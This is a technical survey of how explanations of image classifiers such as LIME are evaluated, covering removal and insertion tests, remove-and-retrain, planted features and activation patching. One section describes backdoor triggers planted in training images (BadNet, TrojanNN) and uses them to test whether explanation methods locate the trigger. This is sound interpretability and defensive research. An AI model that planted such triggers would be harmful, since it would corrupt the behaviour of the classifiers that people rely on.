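A region can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and the reverse is also possible. When a photograph shows two dogs, either dog is enough for the prediction "dog", so neither one is necessary, as in the OR model. When a network recognises a bicycle only if both wheels are visible, each wheel is necessary but not enough on its own, as in the AND model.

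Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both properties formally. Let $x_R$ be the picture with everything outside region $R$ masked, and $x\setminus R$ the picture with only $R$ masked. For a predicted class $c$,

$$R\text{ is sufficient if }\hat c(x_R)=c,\qquad R\text{ is necessary if }\hat c(x\setminus R)\neq c$$

and in both cases no smaller part of $R$ may have the same property.

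The two tests differ because of interactions between superpixels. If the classifier's output is again a constant plus terms $a_S$ that apply only when every superpixel in $S$ is visible, then

$$\text{gain from showing only }R=\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq R}a_S$$

where the gain is relative to a fully masked picture. The loss from removing $R$ contains the same terms, plus every term that combines superpixels inside $R$ with superpixels outside it. If superpixels act independently, there are no such combinations, and gain and loss are equal.

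Sufficiency is fragile in real networks. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet-50 to predict "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more pixels of the same picture changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt. A sufficient set may also produce very little confidence, as when one for "wash basin" gave a probability of 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the whole picture. If the network already predicts the right class for a fully masked picture, the empty set is sufficient, and the test provides no information about the explanation.

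Finding the exact smallest sufficient or necessary region is impractical for images. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes the search as NP-hard and solves a relaxed version. Kelly and Chockler instead reveal pixels in ranked order until the network predicts the original class again. With LIME's ranking, this took about 14% of the image on average, or roughly eight average-sized superpixels at LIME's default settings. With the ranking from their own method, ReX, it took 4%. When the region also had to be necessary and reproduce the original confidence, the two rankings needed 54% and 53% of the image. LIME's top superpixels can therefore be enough to recover the class without recovering the network's confidence in it.

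### Insertion scores

The insertion score extends this test to the whole ranking. The tester starts from a masked or blurred picture, restores the superpixels from most to least important, and plots the class probability. A good explanation raises the probability early, so a larger area under the curve is better. If $q_k$ is the probability with the top $k$ of $d$ equally large superpixels restored, the area is

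$$\text{insertion AUC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2}$$

For four superpixels and probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, it is 0.68.

Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because inserting them into a plain canvas creates sharp edges. Starting from the blur raises every method's score, so the scores depend on the blur as well as on how each method ranks the pixels. On ResNet-50, LIME's insertion AUC was 0.694, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.727 for their own method, RISE.

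*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real picture, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. LIME's random copies almost never show nearly all or nearly none of the superpixels, and its kernel gives nearly empty copies almost no weight. A poor result with only the top five superpixels visible may therefore mean that LIME's superpixel weights extrapolate badly to nearly empty pictures.

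### Cats, dogs and flowers

Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, tested whether LIME's top superpixels were enough for Inception-v3 to classify a picture. They used 12,500 pictures each of cats and dogs, and 734 each of daisies, dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips. In each of five rounds, they trained the network on four fifths of the pictures and ran LIME on the rest, with Quickshift superpixels and 1,000 masked copies of each picture. They then showed the network only the top 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 superpixels, leaving out any without a positive weight. With 25, about half the picture was visible.

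The network classified every intact cat and dog correctly. Its precision for cats was 85% with one superpixel visible and 95% with 25. It did much worse on dogs when few superpixels were visible, and needed 25 to reach 90%.

Shah and Sheppard appear to use "precision" to mean recall, the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly. They report 97% for intact daisies, which matches the 141 of 146 daisies that the network recognised. Precision in the usual sense would be the share of "daisy" predictions that were right, 141 of 284, or 50%. Mistaking dogs for cats doesn't lower the recall for cats, so a network that labelled every heavily masked picture "cat" would score 100% on cats and 0% on dogs.

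Shah and Sheppard explain the gap differently. There are about 400 breeds of dog but only 40 to 50 of cat, so dogs vary more, and the network may treat features that both animals share as feline. This is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the network defaulted to "cat" when few superpixels are visible. If it recognised only 20% of dogs from one superpixel, for example, it would label 80% of dogs as cats, close to the 85% of real cats it labels correctly. The cat result would then be very weak evidence for LIME.

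With 25 superpixels, the network labelled 95% of cats but only 10% of dogs "cat", so a default to "cat" can't explain those results. With fewer superpixels, we can't tell whether the network was defaulting to "cat", because the study reports no results for fully masked pictures or random superpixels. A second network, which Shah and Sheppard trained on fewer pictures, was biased towards "cat" even without masks, mistaking 521 of 10,000 dogs for cats but only 16 of 10,000 cats for dogs. That makes a default more plausible, though the original network showed no such bias on intact pictures.

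The flower results were mixed. Recall for daisies rose from 61% with one superpixel to 84% with 25, but the network also overpredicted daisies on intact pictures, where 143 of its 252 errors were other flowers labelled "daisy". Recall for dandelions reached only 29% with 25 superpixels, compared with 67% on intact pictures, and tulips also did badly. Roses and sunflowers did better with 25 superpixels than on intact pictures, which Shah and Sheppard attribute to LIME filtering out noise.

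A less flattering explanation is that recall could improve simply because the true label was used in choosing which regions to keep. They ran LIME for the correct class, even when the network had predicted another. The network recognised only about half of the intact roses, so many rose explanations kept the regions that most favoured "rose" and hid much of the evidence for the network's original prediction.

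### Training new networks on the explanations

In their second experiment, Shah and Sheppard trained one new network on the pictures they had explained, and one for each number of superpixels on the explanations alone. They tested all of these networks on the intact pictures used to train the original network, and measured performance by F-score, which combines precision and recall. If the explanations contained the important information about each class, the networks trained on them should do about as well as the one trained on whole pictures.

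For cats and dogs, the network trained on whole pictures scored 97%. Training on single superpixels gave only 63% for cats and 53% for dogs, but five superpixels gave 90% for both, and 25 gave 95%. A new network could therefore learn to recognise dogs from five superpixels per picture, even though the original network often failed to recognise a dog from that many.

Sunflowers showed the opposite pattern. The original network classified most of them correctly from their explanations, but networks trained on those explanations classified most real sunflowers as daisies. The F-score for sunflowers rose from 24% with one superpixel to 32% with five and then fell, compared with 56% for training on whole sunflower pictures.

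The second experiment measures what a new network can learn from the superpixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Almost any five patches of a dog might teach a network something about dogs. The study didn't train a comparison network on five random superpixels per picture, which would have shown how much LIME's ranking added. Neither experiment tested whether the original network depended on the top superpixels, because both kept them instead of removing them.

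### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, also train new networks, but on pictures without their most important pixels. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
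3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

Retraining addresses the problem that an ordinary network has never seen masked images. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of pixels from ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. After retraining on images masked in the same way, its accuracy was 63.5%. Most of the original drop was therefore not caused by missing information.

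But the new network is a different model, like the ResNet that Jain and colleagues retrained on masked pictures, and it can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. For example, the wolf classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them. If a tester masks the snow in every picture and retrains, the new network may learn to tell the animals apart by their faces and remain accurate. An explanation that correctly identified the snow would then score poorly on ROAR.

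Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information. A fall in accuracy is therefore the more useful result, though it can also be misleading.

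Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because of the shape of the mask. On pictures of 200 bird species, removing a random 90% of pixels and retraining left an accuracy of 0.62, while removing one random block of the same area left 0.05. Testing LIME this way removes whole superpixels, so LIME could easily beat a method that removes scattered pixels, even if its ranking is no better.

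The mask's position can reveal the answer, just as its outline can. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the mask is always on the same side as the object. A retrained network can learn to read the answer from the mask's position and stay accurate even though the object is gone.

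### Why negative weights distort ROAR

Hooker and colleagues tested three popular gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, on ImageNet and two other datasets. They found that removing the pixels these methods chose lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this result to pixels with negative weights, which ROAR leaves in the image because it removes the pixels with the highest weights first.

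A region with a negative weight can still contain a lot of information about the class. For example, a dataset might have 100 pictures of each of ten animals, with stripes visible on 90 of the tigers, 30 of the cats and none of the other animals. A classifier will probably treat stripes as evidence for "tiger" and against "cat". ROAR then masks the stripes on the tigers, where they have positive weights, and leaves them on the cats. This raises the chance that an animal with visible stripes is a cat from 25% to 100%, so the retrained network can learn that stripes mean "cat". Its accuracy stays higher than it should, although the explanation correctly described the original classifier.

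Parts of the object itself can have negative weights. For example, a patch of fur that raises the "dog" logit by 1 but the "wolf" logit by 2 lowers the probability of "dog" in a two-class network. In handwritten digits, the negatively weighted pixels left after removal sometimes formed a recognisable digit of another class, such as a 4 inside a 9.

### Keep and retrain, keep and fine-tune

The simplest remedy is to remove pixels by the size of their weights, whatever the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, which takes the negative ones out too. They propose three versions, and higher accuracy is better in all of them:

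- Keep-and-retrain (KEAR) trains a new network from scratch on the kept pixels.
- Keep-and-fine-tune (KAFT) starts from the network being explained and trains it further, for fewer rounds and on a fifth of the training pictures.
- KAFT-C retrains only the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into class scores, on a tenth of the pictures. It is about 100 times as fast as KEAR.

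KAFT-C stays closest to the original model because the layers that extract features from the picture don't change. But the final layer does change, so the test still measures what a modified network can do with the kept pixels.

The table shows accuracies for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 90% of each picture removed. The figures come from the extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025). Accuracy with the intact pictures was 94.4%.

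| Test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| KEAR (higher is better) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| KAFT (higher is better) | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

All three methods did worse than random under ROAR and better than random under the other tests. Integrated gradients came first in those other tests, though its lead over SmoothGrad under KEAR was well within the variation between runs. The first two rows can be compared directly, because ROAR leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels and KEAR leaves the highest-ranked tenth. A new network did about equally well on either tenth when SmoothGrad ranked the pixels, and about four points better on the top tenth when integrated gradients ranked them.

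Cai and colleagues take the new rankings as a sign that their tests work, because they expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular, since the point of such a test is to check whether a theoretically attractive method works in practice. The test also favored integrated gradients, because it replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses to measure importance. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on a ResNet-50 but hardly better than random on the transformer SwinT. Averaging it over noisy copies of each picture restored its performance, which supports their view that the method, not the test, had failed.

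Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and found little difference between the methods. The extended version argues that their study compared signed weights with squared ones. Squaring turns large negative weights into large positive ones, so ROAR also removes those pixels, which would exaggerate the differences between methods. This could also help explain why two methods that ignore sign easily beat the random baseline in the original study. Mask shape may be another reason, since both methods tended to remove whole objects.

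Cai and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, not LIME. LIME also produces negative weights, so the same distortion should affect it under ROAR, but nobody can infer its KEAR or KAFT scores from these results. Computing time is one obstacle to measuring them. Running LIME on all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures would take about 65 days on one machine, at the 4.4 seconds per picture that Lindl and colleagues measured. KAFT-C needs only a tenth of the pictures, which would take six or seven days. A tester could keep LIME's top superpixels, retrain the final layer, and do the same with random superpixels of equal total area.

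## What a flip says about how the model decides

Suppose a classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", and masking the snow changes the label to "husky". Masking random superpixels of the same total area rarely does this, and grey, blur and inpainting all give the same result. A removal test can hardly do better, but people could still draw conclusions of very different strength from it:

| Claim | In the husky picture | Evidence needed |
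|---|---|---|
| The output changes under this mask | Greying out the snow changes "wolf" to "husky" | One removal |
| The output depends on this region's content | Something in the snowy area led to the answer "wolf" | Random controls and several replacements |
| The output depends on a particular property of that content | The whiteness of the snow mattered and its texture didn't | Edits that change one property at a time |
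| The model computes its answer by a particular process | A unit in the network detects bright ground and raises the "wolf" score | Measurements and interventions inside the network |

A well-controlled removal test supports the claim about the region's content. It doesn't support a stronger claim about how the model decides, because a mask removes colour, texture, shape and objects together, and the test doesn't examine the network's internals.

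### Which property mattered

Two classifiers can produce the same flip while relying on different properties of the removed superpixel. In an invented example, one classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if the ground is bright and 0.2 otherwise. The other gives 0.9 if the ground has the grainy texture of snow and 0.2 otherwise. Snow is both bright and grainy, and a flat grey patch is neither, so if the snow forms one superpixel, the two classifiers return the same probability for every grey-masked copy. LIME gives the snow a weight of 0.7 in both cases, and removing it causes the same flip. But for a husky on a smooth white floor, the first classifier would return 0.9 and the second 0.2.

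Changing the replacement can sometimes distinguish such cases. LIME's default fill, the superpixel's average colour, keeps the snow's brightness but removes its texture, so only the texture classifier would flip. With a real network, such a flip would be weak evidence, since missingness bias could also cause it.

Editing one property of an image and leaving the rest unchanged is a more direct test than removing superpixels. *LIMEcraft* does this with a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes. The network gave one lesion a 54.79% probability of being a melanocytic nevus, or common mole. Recolouring the lesion changed the prediction to a benign keratosis-like lesion, at 99.80%. Enlarging it made melanoma the most probable class, at 52.86%.

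Recolouring may have changed the prediction only because the network is easy to disturb. Removing the hair from the picture also changed the prediction to melanoma, although hair shouldn't affect the diagnosis. A tester would also need control edits, such as recolouring nearby healthy skin in the same way.

LIME weights can fail to show which shape a classifier detects, even when the classifier responds only to shape. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights for their simple shape detectors depend on which superpixels the shape crosses, not on the shape itself. Suppose a picture contains a straight bar and a zigzag that cross the same four superpixels, and LIME fills hidden superpixels with black. LIME would give each of those four superpixels a weight of 0.125 for both a bar detector and a zigzag detector.

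### Same outputs, different workings

Claims about the internal process face a stricter limit. Let $x_z$ be the picture with superpixels shown or hidden according to the list $z$. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$,

$$f(x_z)=g(x_z)\ \text{ for every } z\in\{0,1\}^d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta^f=\beta^g$$

provided that LIME uses the same copies for both. LIME learns about a classifier only through these outputs. A removal test with the same superpixels and fill adds the output for one more picture of the same kind, so the two classifiers also get the same test score. Extra copies or a better kernel can't help.

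The OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one of two dogs is visible, could compute its output in different ways. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 for a visible dog and 0 for a hidden one. One network could compute $a+b$ and output 1 if the sum is at least 1. Another could compute $(1-a)(1-b)$, which is 1 only when both dogs are hidden, and subtract it from 1. The two networks give the same output on every masked picture, so masking can't distinguish them. Changing their intermediate values can. If the sum in the first network or the product in the second is set to 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

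Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two networks whose outputs match but whose hidden units form very different patterns. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it over all the coordinates draws a picture. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved a network that draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved network has fairly separate parts for separate features, while the trained one splits and mixes them. Changing individual weights alters the evolved network's picture in much more meaningful ways than the trained network's. The comparison shows that such pairs exist, but these are tiny image generators rather than classifiers, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

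Models with the same explanation can also behave differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that infinitely many pairs of models share the same feature scores but respond quite differently when the input changes. The theorem covers linear methods whose scores add up to the total change in output from a baseline. It doesn't apply directly to LIME, whose weights need not add up in this way. For a shape in four pieces, they total 0.5, although hiding everything lowers the output by 1. Still, the bright-ground and grainy-ground classifiers show that LIME has a similar problem.

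### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can check the claim about a region's content more directly if they have planted the cause of a prediction themselves. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small trigger to some training pictures and labels them with one target class. The network learns to predict that class when a picture contains the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures for which it does so.

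One experiment used 250 such pictures, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and two kinds of attack, BadNet and TrojanNN. The researchers removed the top three patches according to each explanation method. A lower success rate is better:

| Patches removed | BadNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Top three by KernelSHAP | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Top three by LIME | 0.574 | 0.11 |
| Top three by feature ablation | 0.47 | 0.098 |
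| Top three by the researchers' own method | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Removing LIME's patches stopped about 89% of the TrojanNN attacks but only 42% of the BadNet ones. There was no random control, but the KernelSHAP result suggests that removing three patches does little to stop BadNet unless they cover the trigger. LIME therefore seems to have found the BadNet trigger in some pictures and missed it in many others.

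However, poor ranking may not be the only reason. Feature ablation removes one patch at a time and records the effect, so it should easily find a trigger that lies within one patch, but it still left a success rate of 0.47. The patches may have cut the trigger into pieces, or the fill may have left part of it working. The researchers knew where the trigger was, so counting how often each method's top three patches covered it would have helped show whether ranking was the whole problem.

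Ribeiro and colleagues also planted a known cause in their husky and wolf classifier, though less strictly. They trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. It predicted "wolf" when the image had snow or a light background, so even here it's unclear whether snow or brightness mattered.

The 27 students in the study first saw ten predictions without explanations. Two were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. At that point 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 25 did after seeing LIME's explanations. The explanations helped them find the right region. But "snow" was the students' interpretation of the highlighted area, and a highlighted patch of snow looks the same whether the classifier uses its texture or its brightness.

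Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's recall on review classifiers that were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, so they could see directly which words each model used. LIME found over 90% of the words that mattered. However, it listed ten words per review, and recall doesn't penalise extra words, so if a tree used only four, LIME could score 100% while also listing six irrelevant words. Words are also ready-made features, whereas superpixels may divide an object or merge it with its background.

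The recall test is good evidence that LIME can find the inputs a model uses, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. A logistic regression adds up the evidence from all its words, while a decision tree tests one word at a time, and each result determines which word it tests next. LIME returns a list of weighted words for both, so even full recall doesn't show which process produced the prediction.

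### Planted features in images

Planting a feature in an image dataset doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built a dataset and models designed so that the relative importance of features would be known, and found that some explanation methods tend to give too much credit to unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that a model could ignore a planted object and rely on the background alone if both predict the label.

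Their own design avoids this by making an alteration to the picture the only thing that predicts its label. They took photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph a random label, positive or negative. They then altered only the positive pictures, by adding a watermark or changing the blur, brightness, hue or pixel noise in part of the picture. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network can beat 50% accuracy in the long run only by using the alteration.

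Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of each explanation fell in the region $F$ where alterations could occur:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The result should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods, including LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would give about 40%. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the alteration, most explanations barely reflected the change.

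Attr% is a stricter test of LIME than removal would be. Suppose LIME divides a picture into 60 equal superpixels and gives the one with the watermark a weight of 0.50. If noise gives the other 59 an average absolute weight of 0.01, the watermark's share of the total is only 0.50/1.09, or 46%. LIME still ranks the watermark far ahead of the rest, and masking it would probably flip the prediction. A low Attr% therefore doesn't prove that LIME's top superpixels are wrong.

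The removal test has a more serious problem with negative pictures, which a network can classify correctly because a watermark is missing. The methods often detected a missing watermark less well than one that was present. LIME can hide a watermark by masking it, but masking is unlikely to create one. An explanation that correctly highlighted the empty corner would therefore still fail the removal test, because covering that corner would leave the prediction at "negative". Testing the explanation would require adding a watermark there.

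Another concern is that LIME's segmentation may miss faint alterations, which are also the ones a person looking through the pictures is most likely to overlook.

### Optimising the score directly

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone uses LIME if removal scores measure the quality of an explanation, since a computer could search directly for the explanation with the best score.

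Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did something similar for images in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image for a given classifier. During training, it repeatedly picks a random number *k*, keeps the top *k* pixels, masks the rest, and adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the predicted class. This approximately maximises the insertion AUC, and when both curves use the same fill, it also improves the deletion AUC.

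Møller and colleagues define faithfulness as the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. Ra-NEM's faithfulness averaged 0.494 over four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. On ResNet50, removing 16.8% of the input was enough to change the prediction with Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24.2% with RISE's. Ra-NEM's explanations changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so it wasn't just outlining the main object. But it came only fifth on VGG16, and the study didn't include LIME.

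One way to read such results is to treat the score as the definition of faithfulness, so that a method that maximises it is the best explanation method. Møller and colleagues present the curves as widely accepted measures. They try to avoid overfitting to one version of the test by training with three kinds of fill and many values of *k*. Ra-NEM did better than RISE and integrated gradients whether the fill was noise, zeros or blur, although its own score on one network ranged from 0.261 to 0.466.

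Zhou and Shah give the most careful argument for this reading. On film reviews, their search achieved a comprehensiveness (the text version of AOPC) of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random order. To check whether the search had merely exploited the score, they planted words in reviews with random labels, much as in the bird experiment. In six versions of that test, the search found a larger share of the planted words than LIME once, a smaller share twice and the same share three times. They take this as reassurance that the search performs about as well as existing methods. That seems fair, but the search was not clearly better than LIME at finding the real cause, despite its clearly higher score.

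On the other reading, a method or model can get a high score without explaining anything. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed how text classifiers respond to incomplete texts without changing their predictions or explanations for complete texts. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 LIME scored on the unmodified classifier.

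The scores correctly describe how Hsia and colleagues' modified model responds to missing words. But few users care how a classifier handles incomplete texts. They want to know what it used in the complete one, and the experiment shows that the scores can completely fail to reflect this. An ordinary classifier isn't built to exploit the test, but missingness bias can cause a similar mismatch by accident.

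The score comes close to defining success at finding the regions that change the output most when masked, so optimising it makes sense for that purpose. It is only evidence of what the classifier relied on in the intact picture. Planted features provide a better check of that, and an explanation method can't optimise for them directly because it has no information about which features were planted.

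### When behaviour is enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its internal computations. LIME is behavioural by design. Ribeiro and colleagues promise only "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation matches how the model behaves near one input. They say a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a complete description of the model. It's therefore unfair to fault LIME for not revealing the network's internal computations.

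A behavioural account is also enough for many practical purposes. For example, someone who learns that a classifier uses snow to identify wolves can tell that it shouldn't, even without knowing how the network detects snow.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with text, one classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 57.3% on a new set of websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read the explanations and marked words to delete. After three rounds, each taking an average of 3.6 minutes per worker, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites.

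This is a strong defence of LIME, but the evidence for it is better for text than for images. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their bird experiments that explanation methods may not reliably reveal spurious cues. They recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that must use a known cue and check that the planned method highlights it. A hospital worried about timestamps on X-rays could add timestamps to pictures with random labels, train a classifier on them and run LIME on it. Even if LIME highlighted the timestamps, it might miss a fainter cue that nobody thought to plant.

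Behavioural accounts are less useful for predicting what a classifier will do in new conditions. Someone who knows that the snowy region mattered can't say whether white sand would have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to describe internal variables and causal pathways, make correct predictions about new examples and hold up when tested by intervention. By that standard, a saliency map (a heatmap of important pixels) may show what the output is sensitive to but not the algorithm that produces it.

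### Evidence from inside the network

Activation patching is one way to test claims about mechanism. A researcher runs the network on two pictures, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In the husky example, a researcher who suspects that a certain group of units detects snow could copy those units' activations from a picture without snow into the run on the snowy husky. If the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky", the units matter to the prediction. Masking can't have caused the change, because every pixel is still in place.

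Even this result would not establish what the units do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate several claims that researchers often conflate. A network may contain information about snow without using it. A component may also affect the output without doing what the researcher thinks it does. For example, the supposed snow units might respond to any bright area. Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what it computes and predicting which later activations should and shouldn't change when someone alters it.

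Redundancy complicates internal interventions just as it complicates removal tests. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which researchers briefly silenced a brain area involved in planning movements. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the planning period ended. If they had silenced only one side, they could have concluded that the area hardly mattered. Some artificial networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, so a small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

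Patching also takes a lot of compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that faster methods give more approximate answers, and that the strongest successes so far concern narrow, well-defined behaviours. A full account of how a large image classifier recognises a wolf would be much harder to produce than a LIME explanation.

Behavioural tests and studies of a model's internal parts can work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp division between them misleading at best, because researchers infer what internal parts do partly from changes in behaviour. A removal test can narrow the search for relevant units. If masking the snow reliably flips the prediction and masking the animal doesn't, a researcher can start with the units that respond to the snow, then edit the snow's brightness and texture separately to see which units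 respond to each.
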